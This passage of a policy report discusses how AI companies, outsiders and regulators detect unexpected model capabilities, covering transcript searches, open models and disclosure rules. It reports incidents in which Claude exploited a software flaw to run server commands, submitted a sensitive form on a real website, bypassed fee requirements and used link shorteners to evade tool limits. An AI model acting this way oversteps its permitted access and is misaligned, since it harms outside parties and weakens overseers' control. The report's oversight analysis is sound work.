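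That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. They included a record of a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

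This result is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but the search depended on knowing what to look for and would have missed a surprising ability that a model displayed offline. Finding the four incidents again is also a weak test of recall, because the company already knew about them when it designed the search. If Claude tends to overlook certain kinds of misconduct, it could also miss them when reviewing its own transcripts.

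Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four more kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

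All these cases involve unintended actions, not necessarily new abilities. But a company that owns both the model and the records can still notice something late, as Anthropic did when it found the January incident seven months afterward.

### What public sources can still show

People who scan public sources reply that many dangers spread beyond the largest companies. Universities publish research, independent developers share code, and people who misuse AI exchange advice. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The UK institute cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

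If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, open models would catch up seven to eleven months after the company first had the ability. A public scan that relied on open models would come far too late to warn of an accident inside the company. It might still be useful against misuse, because an open model gives criminals the ability without the company's safeguards, and some of them will discuss it in public.

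Outsiders also find abilities that developers have missed, as the AI Dungeon players did with step-by-step prompting. The institute's work on scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and break a problem into steps, supports this. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on a software test by almost 40%. Historically, even the strongest new model with a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best model and scaffold together. Public code could therefore show what people can do with an existing model before a company's own tests do, although the institute's most recent results suggest that the gap is closing.

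Public evidence also lets outsiders check what companies say. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey of employees. METR noted that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so the review is a good argument for giving auditors access. But a company can limit an auditor's access and redact the findings, and it can't do that to a demonstration that an independent developer has posted. If a company denies that its public model can do something, a single convincing demonstration refutes the denial. Outsiders can't check claims this way when only the company can use the model.

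Even private systems sometimes leave traces elsewhere. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, and the form Claude submitted went to a real website, so other organisations could have kept records of both. Such records are rarely public, and a website owner may not realise that an AI system was responsible, but they are evidence that the AI company doesn't control.

### What companies have to disclose

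Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to send their safety policies to the EU AI Office. The code names four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for other large-scale risks and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A capability outside these four categories is therefore covered in principle, but the details go to the regulator and may never become public.

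California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. A company that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from certain causes, such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades control. An unfamiliar ability could create such a risk, but the company would first have to recognise the connection.

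In the United States, the newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and their commitments are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

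- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of the company's board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways. These are examples, so a company could report something else, but Mascellino describes no procedure for finding unfamiliar capabilities. The reports go to the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

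| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Does it cover a capability outside the listed categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Most company safety policies | Mainly the company itself | Hardly at all |
| EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Yes, in principle |
| California's SB 53 | The public, through published policies | Only if the company can foresee a listed kind of catastrophe |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's board | Possibly, but with no procedure for finding it |
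| Zoning proposal of 2024 | Government AI safety institutes | Not until experts have defined a red line |

Any of these could usefully include a duty to report in plain language any abilities that surprised the testers, without assigning them to a category. An institute that received these reports from several companies could use embeddings to look for different descriptions of the same ability, as analysts do with public papers. There would probably be few enough confidential reports for specialists to read them all as well.

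The White House accord is an early opportunity to introduce such a duty. According to Mascellino, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and the accord's measures could later become law.
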